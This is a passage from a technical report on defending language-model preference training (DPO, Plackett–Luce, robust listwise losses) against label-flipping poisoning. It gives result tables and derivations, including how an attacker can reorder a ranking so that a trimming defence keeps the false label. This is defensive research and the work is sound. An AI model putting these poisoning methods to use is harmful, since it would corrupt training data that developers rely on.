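
### When the defence costs more than the attack

An attack that flips 30% of labels is far larger than most of the attacks on reward models described so far, which needed between 0.3% and 5%. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack at smaller budgets on three datasets, with 6,000 training pairs each. The first number in each cell is the divergence with ordinary DPO, and the second is the divergence with Trim-K and a penalty:

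| Labels flipped | Stanford Human Preferences | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 / 0.038 | 0.083 / 0.066 | 0.049 / 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110 / 0.039 | 0.120 / 0.071 | 0.071 / 0.030 |

At 5%, the defence at least doubled the divergence on every dataset. These figures can't be set against the earlier table because they compare two responses per prompt instead of 100. The attack was also less successful at small budgets, because a few hundred flips couldn't cancel the gradient at such a distant target. An attacker with a more modest aim, such as reversing one preference, might do relatively more harm with 5%. But that harm would barely change the average divergence, and the trimming rule isn't designed to detect it.

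The defender also has to choose K without knowing the number of flips. If K is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, the defence discards more honest data. Yang and colleagues tried several values against a fixed attack that flipped 20% of labels, and selected the best using a clean policy that a real defender wouldn't have. For hard and soft trimming without a penalty, the best choice was K = 0 (no trimming) in 16 of 18 runs. Trimming with the penalty beat ordinary DPO at every value of K they tried, but the penalty alone also beat ordinary DPO.

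### Training against the worst ranking

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* works with whole rankings instead of pairs. For each prompt, it mixes the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss with the loss on the worst possible ranking of the same responses:

(1 − ρ) · loss(recorded ranking) + ρ · loss(worst ranking).

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is how much the developers distrust each ranking. The worst ranking for the current model lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest, so there is no need to search all 362,880 possible orders of nine responses. This order is worst because the Plackett–Luce loss adds, at each stage, the logarithm of the total strength of the responses not yet picked, and picking the weakest first keeps that total as high as possible.

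With strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and the recorded ranking A, B, C, the ordinary loss is 0.97. The worst ranking, C, B, A, has a loss of 3.04, and the combined loss for ρ = 0.05 is 1.07 (own calculation). The extra term grows as the model becomes more confident, so it discourages large score gaps.

This is the opposite of what noise correction does. Suppose a dataset has 400 pairs that differ in a single feature, split 320 to 80, and an attacker flips 160 of the 320. If each method allows for 10% corruption, the feature's fitted weight is (own calculation):

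| Method | Honest labels, 320 to 80 | After the attack, 160 to 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum likelihood | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 1.95 | −0.51 |
| Discarding the worst-fitting pairs | 2.08 | −0.69 |
| Robust loss, ρ = 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.16 |

Noise correction and discarding both treat the minority of labels as suspect, so they exaggerate whichever preference the majority of labels supports. The robust loss weakens that preference, but none of the three restores the correct sign of the weight. If the methods allowed for the true rate of 40%, the first two would send the weight to minus infinity and the robust loss would set it to zero. Trim-K can't help either, because all 400 pairs have the same length.

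The experiments on UltraFeedback corrupted the training rankings in two ways. Near-tie corruption swaps the two neighbouring responses with the closest ratings, which reverses one of the six pairs. Top-rank corruption moves a lower-ranked response to first place, which reverses one to three. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model reproduces the clean order, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it reverses the order:

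| Corrupted rankings | DPO on pairs | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie, 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie, 100% | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank, 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank, 100% | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The largest gain, from 0.103 to 0.146, came when every ranking had a false winner. Even that gain means the model ordered about 57% of pairs correctly instead of 55% (own calculation). A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 0.119 to 0.154. The other gains are small, and with ρ = 0.10 the 8-billion-parameter model did worse in every row than with the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss. The right ρ is therefore hard to choose without clean rankings to check against.

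Under the most severe corruption, keeping whole rankings helped more than the robust term. DPO on pairs fell almost to chance, probably because every training pair used the false winner, while the model trained with the Plackett–Luce loss could still learn from the order of the remaining responses.

The robust loss protects against a small change in the label of every prompt. It assumes that the true distribution over rankings differs from the recorded one by at most ρ for each prompt. An attacker who replaces one ranking with another changes that prompt's label by the maximum, 1, so the assumption fails for that prompt (own observation). The theory also does not limit how far the trained model can be from one trained on clean data.

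### Trimming whole rankings

Trim-K doesn't extend unchanged to k-way labels (the rest of this part is this report's own derivation). A pairwise label can be false in only one way, and the resulting shift has the same length whichever label is honest, whereas a ranking of four items can be false in 23 ways, and the resulting shifts differ in length.

One might score each ranking by the shift from reversing it. With full breaking, the shift for four responses is the sum of their feature vectors with multipliers 3, 1, −1 and −3. Suppose a and b have the feature value 1, and c and d have −1:

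- for the ranking a, b, c, d, the shift has length 8;
- for a, c, b, d, it has length 4;
- for a, c, d, b, it has length 0.

The score depends on the recorded order, which an attacker can choose. By changing a ranking from a, b, c, d to a, c, d, b, the attacker shifts the gradient by 4 and gives the false ranking a score of 0, so the defence would keep it. The proof for Trim-K also fails, because it requires the set of retained data to be the same whatever the labels are.

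The sum of the lengths of all pairwise feature differences in a list doesn't depend on the order of the items, and no false ranking can shift the gradient by more than this sum. The bound holds for full breaking because each reversed pair contributes at most the length of its feature difference. It also holds for the Plackett–Luce loss at any parameter values, because a pair contributes its feature difference times a probability, and replacing one ranking by another changes this multiplier by at most 1. A defender could therefore drop the K rankings with the largest sums and keep a gradient bound of the same form.

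But the sum is only an upper limit on how far a false ranking can shift the gradient, so it can put prompts in the wrong order. In the example above, the sum is 8 and an attacker can achieve a shift of 8. Four responses with perpendicular features of length 1 have a larger sum, 8.5, but no false ranking of them can shift the gradient by more than 4.5. The defence would therefore drop the less dangerous list first. If lists vary in length, it would also tend to drop the longest, which contain the most honest information, unless the loss divides by the number of pairs.

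For full breaking, a defender can find the exact worst case by trying every order and taking the longest reversal. A ranking and its reverse give the same length, so this takes 12 calculations for a list of four and 181,440 for a list of nine. This method doesn't work for the Plackett–Luce loss because its shifts depend on the current scores.

Developers who use full breaking can more simply apply Trim-K to the individual pairs, as long as K counts pairs. To cover 330 reversed rankings of four, K must be at least 1,980. The guarantee then also covers flips scattered over the whole dataset, so it is more pessimistic than necessary for an attacker who can only submit rankings.

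### Where the proofs need linear scores

Some of the algebra holds whatever network produces the scores. The noise-corrected loss still has the right average, and sorting still finds the worst ranking for the robust listwise loss.

Guarantees about the final model need more assumptions. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of noise-corrected DPO vanishes with enough data when the policy is log-linear and the feature differences span the feature space. For a neural policy, their bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove, which depends on how strongly the network's outputs curve as its parameters change. The robust listwise loss is convex for log-linear policies, so training on a fixed dataset can provably approach the minimum loss, but there is no such guarantee for a deep network. Mandal and colleagues need linearity throughout because their search for the least favourable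 reward relies on a function that is convex only in the linear case.

Trim-K's guarantees also assume a log-linear policy. They carry over to a linear reward model if β is 1 and the reference policy is left out (own derivation). They don't cover neural networks, where the shift caused by a flip changes during training. A pair that looked harmless at the start can therefore become influential later.

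Yang and colleagues ran a first test with a nonlinear policy, a network with one hidden layer of eight units on top of frozen text features. It had 272 trainable parameters (own calculation) and 6,000 training pairs. With 30% of labels flipped by a targeted attack, the divergence from the clean policy was:

| Training method | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.213 | 0.141 |
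| Trim-K | 0.297 | 0.115 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.241 | 0.128 |

The pattern matches the linear experiments. Trimming alone made the attack more damaging, trimming with a penalty helped, and at 5% flips every method with a penalty did worse than ordinary DPO. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence of Trim-K with a penalty from 0.115 to 0.106. The proofs don't cover this version, since the set of discarded pairs changes during training.
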